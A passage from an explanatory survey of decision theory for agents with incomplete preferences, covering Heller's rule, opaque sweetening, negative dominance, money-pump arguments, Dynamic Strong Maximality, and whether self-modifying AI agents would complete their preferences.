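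A completion of the agent's preferences over these three sure outcomes could still put C first, but considering lotteries rules this out. A fair coin toss between A and B has average ratings of (2, 2), so the agent strictly prefers the toss to C. Any expected utility function that respects this preference must give A or B a higher value than C.

Evren gives the example of Klaus, an academic who has to book a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing whether she prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in each, and a third serves both but less well. Klaus can't rank any two of the three, but he would do better to pick one of the specialists at random than to book the third. Evren proves that, under his conditions on preferences, Heller's rule permits exactly those available options that would still be maximal if the agent could also choose any mixture of the available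 options. This is a good reason to reject the third restaurant if Klaus can toss a coin, but a weaker one if he can't, since he then can't get the mixture that beats it.

Maximality and Heller's rule agree if the available set is convex, meaning that it already contains every mixture of its members. This theorem, due to Evren, requires strict preferences to be transitive, satisfy independence and survive any small enough change to either lottery. Such preferences have his representation, in which one lottery is strictly preferred to another only if every function in a compact, convex set ranks it higher. A lottery that is best under one function is maximal, because no other lottery can beat it under every function. The proof of the converse uses a separating hyperplane.

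1. Let p be a maximal lottery. For each available lottery q, list how much expected utility the agent would gain or lose under each function by switching from p to q.
2. Since the agent can mix the available lotteries, these lists form a convex set. No list has only positive entries, because the agent would then strictly prefer that lottery to p.
3. A separating hyperplane therefore gives the functions non-negative weights, not all zero, under which no list has a positive total. So p is best under the corresponding weighted average of the functions, which belongs to the set because the set is convex.

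Economists call this method scalarisation. It replaces a comparison on many functions with ordinary maximisation problems, one for each function. Evren also applies it to games. If we give each player one of their utility functions and look for equilibria in which nobody randomises, we find exactly the equilibria that no player could improve on by randomising.

Scalarisation can fail for preferences that satisfy the axioms of Dubra and colleagues, such as those of the original agent with two scales. Suppose the average ratings of the available lotteries fill a quarter-circle, with A and B at the ends of the curve. A is maximal because no other lottery rates as high on the first scale. But A is best only when λ = 1, because with any weight on the second scale, a lottery slightly further along the curve scores higher. We therefore have to allow λ = 1 to find every maximal lottery. But when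 the agent faces (4, 0), (4, 1) and their mixtures, λ = 1 permits (4, 0) even though (4, 1) is better, so no fixed set of weights works in both cases.

Evren's version of the agent avoids the problem, but it has no preference for (4, 1) over (4, 0), so it may pass up an improvement that requires no tradeoff. Evren thinks this drawback is reasonable if representation theorems are meant to help economists calculate choices rather than to establish how people ought to choose. He also notes that, by Aumann's results, the original agent needs no such change when the available lotteries consist of all mixtures of finitely many options, because every maximal lottery is then best under some one-way utility.

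### Opaque sweetening

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) raised a problem for agents who still have no preference between two options after one is slightly improved. Suppose a fair coin determines what such an agent gets from each of two gambles.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened gamble | A+ | B |
| Plain gamble | B | A |

The sweetened gamble has average ratings of (2.5, 2.5) and the plain one (2, 2), so every admissible utility function ranks the sweetened gamble higher. Yet on heads the sweetened gamble gives A+ and the plain one gives B, and on tails they give B and A respectively. The agent has a gap between the two outcomes in each case, so it knows before the toss that it won't prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome to the plain one's, however the coin lands.

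Hare considers two responses. Prospectism permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one coherent completion of the agent's preferences. This amounts to Heller's rule and requires the agent to take the sweetened gamble. Deferentialism, which Hare discusses in *The Limits of Kindness*, allows the agent to defer to its better-informed self. If the agent would have no preference once it knew how the coin had landed, it may have none now, so it may take either gamble. Hare leans towards prospectism.

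*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2014) rejects prospectism because it violates a principle the paper calls Competitiveness, that competitive options are permissible. An option is competitive if, in every state, its outcome isn't worse than the outcome of any alternative. The principle applies only when the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely the states are. Otherwise, someone who hears an air-raid siren could justify staying outside the shelter by reasoning that they will either die or survive, and would be more comfortable outside in both cases. The plain gamble is competitive, so Bales and colleagues consider it permissible.

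Bales and colleagues support the principle with a case in which one option gives A+ in both states, while the other gives A in one state and B in the other. Dominance doesn't settle the choice because it requires the first option to be at least as good in every state, and the agent has a gap between A+ and B. They think the agent should still choose A+, and they explain this with Strong Competitiveness, which requires the agent to choose a competitive option if only some options are competitive.

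The intuition is less secure for the agent with two scales. If the states are equally likely, the agent must choose between (5, 1) for sure and average ratings of (2, 2). An agent that took the second scale seriously could reasonably choose the latter.

### The case for stochastic dominance

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that the agent must prefer the sweetened gamble. They appeal to stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes. Both gambles offer an even chance of either job, but the sweetened one offers job A on better terms. It shouldn't matter which side of the coin goes with which job.

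The principle needs a careful definition when preferences are incomplete. The usual definition compares two lotteries by their probabilities of giving something at least as good as each possible outcome. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) considers a lottery that gives (2, 2) with a probability slightly above two-thirds and (0, 0) otherwise. By the usual definition, it dominates an equal chance of (2, 0), (0, 2) or (2, 2), even though (0, 0) is worse than all three. Lederman instead matches the outcomes of the two lotteries in equal portions of probability, and requires each outcome of the dominant lottery to be at least as good as its match, with at least one strictly better. The sweetened gamble meets this stricter test, with A+ matched to A and B matched to B.

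Francis and Gustafsson reply to two arguments for judging gambles state by state, one of which is the argument from deference. Suppose one gamble pays A+ on heads and A on tails, and another pays the reverse. However the coin lands, a fully informed agent would prefer one gamble to the other, but an agent who doesn't yet know the result should be indifferent. Deference is therefore not always appropriate, and defenders of the argument need to explain why an agent may defer to a lack of preference in particular.

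The other argument is that gambles matter only because of their outcomes, and the sweetened gamble can't lead to an outcome the agent prefers. Francis and Gustafsson point out that if an agent ignores gaps, it should prefer any gamble that gives a preferred outcome in one state and never gives a worse one. That rule leads to cyclic preferences when there are three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
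|---|---|---|---|
| f | A+ | B | A |
| g | A | A+ | B |
| h | B | A | A+ |

Gamble f has a better outcome than g in state 1, and the agent has a gap between the two gambles' outcomes in each of the other two states. The rule therefore requires the agent to prefer f to g, and likewise g to h and h to f. Someone who accepts only Competitiveness avoids this cycle, because that principle permits choices without requiring any preference. But they need a reason to treat gaps as neutral when deciding which choices are permitted and not when forming preferences.

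Francis and Gustafsson think the considerations in favour of an outcome are what matter about it. They imagine someone who can't choose between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. This person has two options, and a coin flip decides which option leads to which career. If one option adds $1 to the salary whichever career it leads to, the considerations of fulfilment balance out and the financial ones favour that option.

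They also give a direct argument, which assumes transitivity and the sure-thing principle, under which the agent's preference between two gambles depends only on the states where their outcomes differ. The argument also assumes that if X is at least as good as Y on every scale, the agent doesn't mind whether it gets X on heads and Y on tails or the reverse. Let Z = (0, 0), which is no better than A or B on either scale, and consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

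| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Z |
| 2 | Z | B | A |
| 3 | B | Z | A |
| 4 | B | A | Z |

Each gamble differs from the one before only by swapping Z with A or B, so the agent is indifferent between the two. By transitivity, it is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give Z in state 3, so by the sure-thing principle the agent doesn't mind whether it gets A in state 1 and B in state 2 or the reverse. It is therefore indifferent between the plain gamble and one that gives A on heads and B on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than that one on heads and the same on tails, so the agent must prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one.

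Defenders of Competitiveness must give up one of these assumptions. For instance, an agent could prefer one gamble to another only if the first did at least as well in every state. Its preferences would satisfy transitivity and the sure-thing principle, but it couldn't rank a prize of $100 on heads against a prize of $1 on tails. That inability is worse than a preference for the sweetened gamble.

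This dispute cannot arise in the von Neumann-Morgenstern framework. There, A on heads and B on tails is the same lottery as B on heads and A on tails, so the expected multi-utility theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent between them.

### Negative dominance

Lederman studies a weaker principle, negative dominance, which does apply to lotteries. If an agent strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q, it must strictly prefer some possible outcome of p to some possible outcome of q. The principle allows the agent to prefer the sweetened gamble, because the agent prefers A+ to A. But it does not allow the agent to prefer a coin toss between A and B to C, because the agent prefers neither A nor B to C. The rationale is that the agent will end up with an outcome, not with the lottery itself.

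Lederman proves that negative dominance conflicts with independence. Suppose a consumer rates changes in holdings by the number of apples and oranges gained, and is risk-neutral when only one kind of fruit is at stake.

1. The consumer is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0), and also between (0, 0) and an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4). By independence, it is indifferent between (0, 0) and an equal chance of all four.
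2. Now replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Both changes are improvements, so by independence the consumer strictly prefers the new lottery to (0, 0).
3. Two outcomes of the new lottery, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in oranges, so an even chance of them is as good as (4, −2). Likewise, an even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4). By independence, the whole lottery is as good as an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4).

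The consumer therefore strictly prefers an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) to (0, 0), although it has a gap between (0, 0) and each of these outcomes.

The conflict remains even if the consumer accepts some trades. Someone who would give up an orange for five apples, or an apple for five oranges, still has both gaps. Lederman also shows that the consumer need not be risk-neutral. It is enough, roughly, that any lottery over one kind of fruit is exactly as good as some sure amount between its best and worst results, and that any sure amount of that fruit is as good as some lottery over a better and a worse amount.

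Francis and Gustafsson respond by rejecting negative dominance. In their example, a job comes with either a guaranteed package of $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, or an even chance of two other packages, one with $100,000 and 55 days and the other with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holiday linearly would presumably prefer the guaranteed package, even if they don't prefer it to either of the others. The example shows that this preference has an intelligible basis, though it won't persuade a committed defender of negative dominance, who doubts that averages across two packages matter when the employee will get only one.

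Lederman explores giving up independence instead. In his theory, the agent values a lottery at its average ratings only if the agent can rank all the lottery's outcomes against one another. An even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) is then as good as (1, 1), and so better than (0, 0). An even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) has the same average ratings, but the agent cannot rank it against (0, 0). He proves that this theory is consistent with both negative dominance and stochastic dominance.

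The resulting violations of independence are hard to explain. The agent is indifferent between (0, 0) and each of two lotteries, one over apples and one over oranges, but not between (0, 0) and a coin toss that decides which lottery it gets. People who make Allais's choices can say that they value the security of a sure prize, but Lederman doesn't see how that explanation could apply here. He also found no simple utility formula for the theory.

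| Approach | A coin toss between A and B, or C? | Sweetened or plain gamble? | Principle given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-utility, with average ratings | Coin toss | Sweetened | Negative dominance |
| Lederman's theory | Either | Sweetened | Independence |
| Competitiveness | Either | Either | Stochastic dominance |

The multi-utility theorems remain true on any of these approaches, but they apply to far fewer agents if we accept negative dominance. Lederman proves that an agent with two scales violates negative dominance if it has a multi-utility representation and is neutral towards risk on each scale, because it must then value every lottery by its average rating on each scale.

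Some agents have a multi-utility representation and also satisfy negative dominance. In Lederman's example, the agent's set of utility functions contains every function that never falls when a rating rises. This agent can compare very few lotteries. It has a gap between (1, 0) for sure and an even chance of (0, 0) or (10, 0), even though every outcome scores 0 on the second scale.

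## Can such agents be led into sure losses?

A money pump is a series of choices that are each reasonable but together lead to a bad result. A pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require every step, and non-forcing if they merely permit some steps. Cycles of strict preference expose an agent to forcing pumps. The obvious pumps for agents with gaps in their preferences are non-forcing, and philosophers disagree about whether a forcing pump exists for these agents.

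### Strict cycles

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the earliest example, in which a dean offers a job candidate three contracts.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| X | Full professor | $5,000 |
| Y | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| Z | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers X to Y and Y to Z, because each gain in prestige costs only a little pay. But they prefer Z to X, because Z pays much more. Starting with X, they pay the dean $20 to swap it for Z, another $20 to swap Z for Y, and another $20 to swap Y for X. They end up with X again and $60 less.

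A candidate who knew which offers were coming could avoid this by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first. Suppose there are exactly three offers, and only the last has a fee.

1. At the last offer, the candidate would pay to swap Y for X, because they prefer X to Y by more than the fee.
2. Taking Y at the second offer therefore means ending up with X less the fee. The candidate prefers Z to that, so they would keep Z.
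3. The first offer is therefore a choice between X and Z, and the candidate takes Z.

The candidate makes one swap, pays nothing and stops.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this defence with an exploiter who repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in total. Refusing to swap Z for Y at the second offer no longer helps, because the agent would accept the same offer when it was repeated and end up with Y, and it prefers X less the fee to Y. The agent reasons backwards in this way, accepts all three offers and pays.

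This pump has a weakness. The reasoning requires the agent to trust its own judgement even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by putting the fee first. The agent holds X and receives up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. pay a fee and keep X;
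2. swap X for Y;
3. swap X for Z.

The agent would accept the third offer, because it prefers Z to X. The second offer is therefore a choice between Y and Z, and the agent would take Y. The first is a choice between Y and X minus the fee, so the agent pays the fee, although it could have kept X for free by refusing all three offers. The argument requires the agent to trust itself only at points it can reach without having chosen irrationally, because by this reasoning it should stop at once.

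The same construction works for cycles of any length. If small changes in money don't alter the agent's preferences, the exploiter can also lengthen the series until the agent pays more than $1,000,000 at the first offer.

### Can a cyclic agent refuse to pay?

The agent could resolve at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson considers the third offer, where the agent strictly prefers Z to the X it is holding. If it refuses anyway, it acts against its own preference. If it changes its preferences so that it no longer wants Z, the argument has succeeded, since it was meant to show that something was wrong with the original preferences. And if it refuses because it dislikes being pumped, that reason no longer applies, because nobody can pump it at that point.

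Arif Ahmed proposes a rule called self-regulation. The agent avoids, if it can, any option that might lead to a result it would not have chosen from everything available at the start. It would never choose X less a fee when it could have X, so it refuses the first offer above. Gustafsson replies with a gamble that gives an equal chance of X, Y or Z. The agent can pay one fee to settle for the gamble as it stands, or pay nothing and wait for the result. If it waits, the exploiter will offer to swap the contract it gets for the one it prefers to that, for two fees, and the agent will accept whichever contract it has. Waiting therefore gives it an equal chance of each contract less two fees, which is worse than paying one fee now. Self-regulation doesn't help, because both courses are worse than the free gamble and the agent must take one of them.

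These replies make a good case that strict cycles are irrational. They give weaker grounds for predicting that an agent with cyclic preferences will lose money, because an agent with a firm enough policy of refusing the trades would keep its money, whether or not the policy was rational.

### Indifference that is not transitive

Luce's coffee drinker strictly prefers a cup with no sugar to one with 1.2 grams, but is indifferent between either of these and a cup with 0.6 grams. The drinker has no strict cycle over cups of coffee, but Gustafsson gives a method that turns preferences like these into a strict cycle over gambles. The method assumes that an agent prefers one gamble to another if the first gamble's result is at least as good in every event and strictly better in at least one. Suppose there are three equally likely events.

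| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 g | 1.2 g | 0.6 g |
| g | 1.2 g | 0.6 g | 0 g |
| h | 0.6 g | 0 g | 1.2 g |

Gamble f gives a better cup than g in event 1, and the drinker can't taste the difference between their cups in the other two events. The drinker therefore prefers f to g and, by the same reasoning, g to h and h to f. These preferences form a strict cycle, so an exploiter can use the money pump for strict cycles.

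The method works for any three options with X ≻ Y, Y ≿ Z and Z ≿ X, the pattern that Suzumura consistency forbids. But the drinker can reject the assumption about gambles. All three gambles give an equal chance of each cup, so someone who cares only about the probabilities of the results, like the agents in the theory of Hara and colleagues, is indifferent among them.

Gustafsson's other method assumes that any small fee breaks a tie. A drinker who is indifferent between two cups must then prefer either cup without a fee to the other with one, which again produces a strict cycle. If small fees do not break the tie, Gustafsson treats the indifference as he treats a gap, so the argument then depends on his case against gaps.

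### Two decision trees for an agent with a gap

The agent with two scales strictly prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of them. Two short sequences of offers show what can go wrong.

- **The souring tree.** The agent holds A+ and can swap it for B. If it does, it can then swap B for A. An agent that makes both swaps ends up with A, although it could have kept A+.
- **The sweetening tree.** The agent holds A and can swap it for B. If it does, it can then swap B for A+. An agent that refuses the first swap ends up with A, although it could have had A+.

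The agent suffers a loss in the souring tree and misses a gain in the sweetening tree. Its preferences don't force either outcome, because each wrong choice is between options with a preferential gap, and its preferences would also have allowed the other choice.

Simple rules for handling gaps tend to work in one tree and fail in the other. An agent that swaps whenever the new option is no worse reaches A+ in the sweetening tree but ends up with A in the souring tree. An agent that swaps only for something strictly better keeps A+ in the souring tree but also keeps A in the sweetening tree. An agent that chooses arbitrarily across gaps can fail in both.

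Heller's rule does no better if the agent applies it separately to each offer. In the souring tree, the agent could give the first scale a weight of 0.2 at the first offer, which favours B over A+, and 0.8 at the second, which favours A over B. Gustafsson discusses a similar example from Rabinowicz, in which an agent is undecided between two complete rankings and follows a different one at each step.

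### A forcing pump for gaps?

An agent could protect itself by following a cautious rule that Gustafsson calls precautionary backward induction. Under this rule, the agent rejects one option in favour of another if the first might lead to something worse than the second might, and the reverse is not true. In the souring tree, the agent keeps A+, because swapping it for B might lead to A, which is worse than A+, and keeping A+ can't lead to anything worse than what swapping might bring. In the sweetening tree, the agent gives up A, because A is worse than A+, which it might get by swapping.

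Gustafsson then turns this caution against the agent. Suppose it holds A+ and will receive up to four offers, with fees too small to close any gap. Accepting an offer ends the series, and an agent that refuses all four keeps A+ for nothing. The offers are:

1. keep A+ and pay one fee;
2. keep A+ and pay two fees;
3. swap A+ for B;
4. swap A+ for B and pay one fee.

Working backwards, the agent reasons as follows.

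- At the fourth offer, there is a gap between A+ and B less one fee, so it might choose either.
- Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with B less one fee, which is worse than B, and could not leave it with anything better than B. It would accept the third offer.
- The second offer is then a choice between B and A+ less two fees. There is a gap between these too, so it might choose either.
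- Refusing the first offer might therefore leave it with A+ less two fees, and could not leave it with anything better than A+ less one fee. It pays one fee at once.

The precautionary rule makes every step compulsory, so this is a forcing pump. Gustafsson derives the part of this rule that he needs from the souring tree. Making both swaps there is irrational, so at least one of the swaps must be irrational. He assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. When the agent chooses between B and A, A+ is already out of reach, so taking A is not irrational. The irrational choice must therefore be giving up A+. Gustafsson adds that whether this first choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so swapping A+ for B is irrational even if the agent then keeps B.

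The conclusion applies even to an agent that is certain it will keep B, and Gustafsson accepts this. This is strange, because such an agent is in effect choosing between A+ and B, and its preferences allow either, yet the argument implies that it should not take B. The natural explanation is that separability is false for agents with gaps in their preferences, and that what an agent has already turned down can affect what it should do next.

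### Rules that protect the agent

The simplest protection is status-quo maintenance, in which the agent gives up what it has only for something strictly better, as under Bewley's inertia assumption. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, defends agents who choose this way. The agent with two scales would keep A when offered B, and keep B when offered A+, yet swap A for A+. These choices can look irrational, because an observer who took each one to reveal a weak preference would conclude that the agent's preferences were intransitive. But each swap is a strict improvement, so if strict preference is transitive, no series of swaps can leave the agent worse off than when it started.

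Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, uses the same idea to answer philosophers who think "better than" is not transitive. He suggests that rational agents may find some options incommensurate and reasonably stay with the status quo.

Status-quo maintenance requires neither memory nor foresight, but it misses the gain in the sweetening tree. An agent that can see the whole tree could apply the rule to plans instead of individual swaps. Swapping twice leads from A to A+, a strict improvement, so the agent would adopt that plan.

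The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different policy, under which the agent never chooses an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. In the souring tree, an agent that has given up A+ for B will refuse A. The policy also stops Gustafsson's pump for gaps. An agent that has refused B at the third offer will not take B less a fee at the fourth, and an agent that has refused to pay one fee will not pay two. The agent can therefore safely refuse the first offer.

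Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and uses backward induction. Suppose the policy forbids P because P is worse than T, which the agent has turned down. Suppose also that the only other option left is Q, which is strictly worse than P. By transitivity, Q is also worse than T. Everything the agent could get by turning down T was therefore worse than T, so an agent with foresight would have taken T.

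A cyclic agent can't use this defence, because a policy of never completing a money pump would require it to refuse things it strictly prefers.

Thornley's policy alone doesn't rule out keeping A in the sweetening tree, because the agent hasn't yet turned down A+. Rules that compare whole plans avoid this. The Caprice rule allows any plan that is best under at least one admissible utility function, as long as the agent uses the same function throughout. A+ has a higher utility than A whenever the weight on the first scale is strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent ends up with A+ or B in both trees. Weights of 0 and 1 are unsafe, as they are in single choices.

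### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that does not refer to utility functions. It extends strong maximality, the rule that Bradley proposed for single choices. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

- the plan is strongly maximal among those still available;
- no other plan that meets the first condition was strictly better than it at an earlier stage.

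In both trees, the agent first rejects the plans that lead to A, because A+ is available. In the sweetening tree it therefore has to give up A. In the souring tree it may swap A+ for B. Once it has B, only A and B remain, and strong maximality alone would allow either. The second condition rules out A, because the plan of keeping B has the same result as before, while the plan of taking A was never acceptable compared with everything the agent could have had.

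 Keeping A+ was an acceptable plan at the start, and the agent strictly prefers its result to A.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works against it, and opportunistic if it also avoids non-forcing pumps, so that it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. Status-quo maintenance makes the two-scale agent unexploitable but not opportunistic, as the sweetening tree shows.

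The main theorems concern agents whose preferences are Suzumura consistent, which includes all agents with transitive preferences.

| How the agent chooses | What it knows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong maximality, one offer at a time | No uncertainty | Unexploitable |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality, choosing the best-looking plan afresh at each step | No uncertainty, or events whose probabilities don't depend on its later plans | Opportunistic |
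| Strong maximality with backward induction | No uncertainty | Not always opportunistic |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality with backward induction | Uncertainty of any kind the framework covers | Opportunistic |

The first result follows almost directly from Suzumura consistency. An agent can be forced into a loss only if each swap is a strict improvement and the last holding is strictly worse than an earlier one. These preferences would form a cycle of the kind that Suzumura consistency excludes.

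Ordinary strong maximality can fail under backward induction because it compares options only locally. An agent that looks only at the choice between A and B can't take into account that A+ rules out A. The extra condition in Dynamic Strong Maximality adds this information.

The last result also covers problems in which the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This happens, for example, when someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction.

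Gustafsson treats only exploitation, not missed gains, as a sign of irrationality, because even an agent with complete and transitive preferences can be unable to avoid missing a gain. Suppose an agent gets an endless series of offers, each for more money than the last. It can stop at any point and keep the money, but if it never stops, it has to return everything and pay a fee. Wherever it stops, it could have gained more by stopping later. Petersen's theorems avoid this problem because they concern trees with finitely many plans.

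### Memory and foresight

Under both Thornley's policy and Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that gave up A+ for B will refuse to swap B for A, while an agent that had B from the start may accept. Gustafsson regards this as a mistake about sunk costs. He sees nothing irrational in taking A once A+ is no longer available, because the reason for avoiding A has gone.

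The best reply is that the agent can avoid a loss by reliably refusing A, even if taking A would not be irrational. It has a preferential gap between A and B, so it can choose between them by any rule without acting against its preferences, and a rule based on its history prevents the loss. Gustafsson's principle may still be a correct account of what rationality requires.

*Choices without preferences* gives some support to this reply.

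The 2025 article analyses how people with incomplete preferences could choose rationally, and uses this to explain several supposed errors, including the sunk cost effect and attachment to the status quo.

The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* also questions the money pumps for cyclic preferences. It does not defend such preferences, but questions whether arguments with such unrealistic assumptions can establish a principle of rationality. An agent with incomplete preferences can use memory to choose between options it does not rank, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences has to use it to overrule a strict preference.

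An agent may have to remember everything it has turned down. The Caprice rule requires less memory, because the agent only has to remember which weight it is using. An agent that kept the same weight permanently would behave as if its preferences were complete, which raises the question of whether these rules gradually complete an agent's preferences.

The other objection is that the rules require the agent to know which offers are coming. Suppose an agent chooses B over A+, then unexpectedly loses B and has to choose between A and A minus a fee. Both are worse than A+, so Thornley's policy forbids both. If an agent can be surprised, the policy therefore needs an exception for cases where it forbids every remaining option.

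Surprises also cause missed gains. In the sweetening tree, an agent that doesn't know about the second offer may keep A and later find out that it could have had A+. Petersen replies that complete preferences would not have prevented this, because an agent that is indifferent between A and B may also keep A and have the same regret. For agents that discover new options as they go, Petersen proposes a stricter rule, under which they never choose something if they knew that they could have had something better before.

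Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone with more information need not be a sign of irrationality. But surprise offers matter for predictions about real agents. Without foresight, even the dean's simple pump works against a candidate with cyclic preferences, while status-quo maintenance still protects an agent whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

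### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley argues that there are no "coherence theorems", and the results usually cited as such support his claim. Such theorems would show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some way and better off in none, unless it acts as an expected utility maximiser. Writers on AI safety often appeal to these theorems and infer that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.

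| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected utility representation | Any claim about dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs violate the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
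| The complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probabilities that rule out no state | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest, since it is about dominated policies. But it assumes the agent can already rank the results in each state, so it doesn't apply to the agent with two scales. Thornley traces the broader claim to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who set out to derive expected utility from an absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley argues that Omohundro overlooked completeness and so mistook acyclic preferences for transitive ones.

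Gustafsson's book argues for all the axioms, but its conclusions depend on premises such as separability. One could state those premises as axioms and call the result a theorem, but the more important question is whether capable agents must satisfy them. Petersen's results show that they need not, at least for completeness, because an agent can have gaps in its preferences, never act against those preferences and still avoid dominated strategies.

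Much of the rest of Gustafsson's case also depends on completeness. He notes that his argument for transitivity relies on completeness, his argument for independence on both, and his argument for continuity on the other three axioms. If the argument for completeness fails, none of these arguments establishes its axiom. The argument for continuity also shows only that an agent may pay a fixed fee for an arbitrarily small change in probability, which is not quite a money pump.

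The argument against strict cycles does not assume completeness, so it still applies to agents with incomplete preferences. This supports one answer from Thornley's critics, who say that avoiding money pumps still requires preferences to form at least a partial order. Thornley's side can reply that foresight lets an agent avoid the simple pump, but foresight doesn't help against the pump that charges its fee at the start. The critics' answer still claims too much, because a partial order must be transitive. The preferences of Bradley's teacher are Suzumura consistent but not transitive, and by Petersen's theorems the teacher is also protected from sure losses.

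Critics also argue that anyone who can build an agent with gaps in its preferences and a protective rule could build an equally capable agent with complete preferences, which would need no such rule. If so, designers have a reason to prefer the simpler agent, but it doesn't follow that an agent with gaps will suffer losses.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell further object that an agent with gaps like those between B and the other two options would have reason to commit itself to more complete preferences.

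## Would such an agent change its own preferences into complete and transitive ones?

An agent that can modify itself can choose its own preferences. Omohundro claimed that self-improving AI systems would turn themselves into expected utility maximisers, because any other way of choosing wastes resources, and a system that can inspect and rewrite itself would notice the waste and remove it.

Whether he was right depends on how an agent judges such a change. Presumably it works out what it would do with and without the change, and compares the results using its current preferences. An agent that strictly prefers X to Y has a reason to keep that preference, because if it came to prefer Y, it would choose Y. An agent with a gap in its preferences has a reason to close the gap only if the gap leaves it worse off by its current preferences and closing it would prevent that.

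### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's post *Why Subagents?* describes agents whose gaps can leave them worse off in this way. It models such an agent as a committee of utility maximisers who must all approve any change. In its example, the agent prefers pizza with pepperoni, mushroom or both to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either alone. If it has only one of the toppings, it won't swap it for the other. One committee member wants pepperoni whatever else is on the pizza, and the other wants mushroom, so each vetoes the swap that the other would like. In the same model, the agent with two scales has one committee member for each scale.

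This is a multi-utility representation combined with status-quo maintenance. The smallest possible number of members is called the order dimension of the preferences.

The post treats a gap as attachment to the status quo because this can explain choices that depend on history. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. No ranking of the cities describes this person's preferences. A ranking can describe them if we split New York into two states, one for each place of origin, and leave a gap between the two. The gap does no harm, because nobody can swap the place they came from. Similarly, what a financial market will buy depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, who never agree to redistribute it. A market can therefore be hard to exploit without having a utility function.

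But like any agent that maintains the status quo one swap at a time, such a committee misses the gain in the sweetening tree.

### The contract argument

Wentworth originally saw nothing wrong with such committees. Nate Soares persuaded him that their members would agree to give up some of their vetoes, and Wentworth and Lorell then set out the argument.

Their committee has two members, John and David, who share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. From best to worst, John ranks the other three toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each of these, so the committee has a gap there. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy therefore correspond to A+, A and B. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness.

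Suppose the pair starts with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability 0.5, and gets at most one offer. If they have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy with probability 0.4. If they have anchovy, someone offers them pepperoni with probability 0.8. John vetoes the swap to anchovy and David vetoes the swap to pepperoni, so they always keep what they have.

Now suppose John accepts the swap to anchovy with probability x, and David accepts the swap to pepperoni with probability y. The first swap moves a probability of 0.5 × 0.4x = 0.2x from mushroom to anchovy. The second moves 0.5 × 0.8y = 0.4y from anchovy to pepperoni. The chance of anchovy stays at 0.5 when y is half of x, and the gain is then largest when x = 1 and y = ½. With those values, a probability of 0.2 moves from mushroom to pepperoni, which both members prefer.

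The table shows why the contract needs the right probabilities. It gives John utilities of 10 for pepperoni, 5 for mushroom and 0 for anchovy, and David utilities of 10 for anchovy, 1 for pepperoni and 0 for mushroom.

| Swaps accepted | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Both, always | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
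| To anchovy always, to pepperoni half the time | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| To anchovy only, always | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.5 | 7 |
| To pepperoni only, half the time | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

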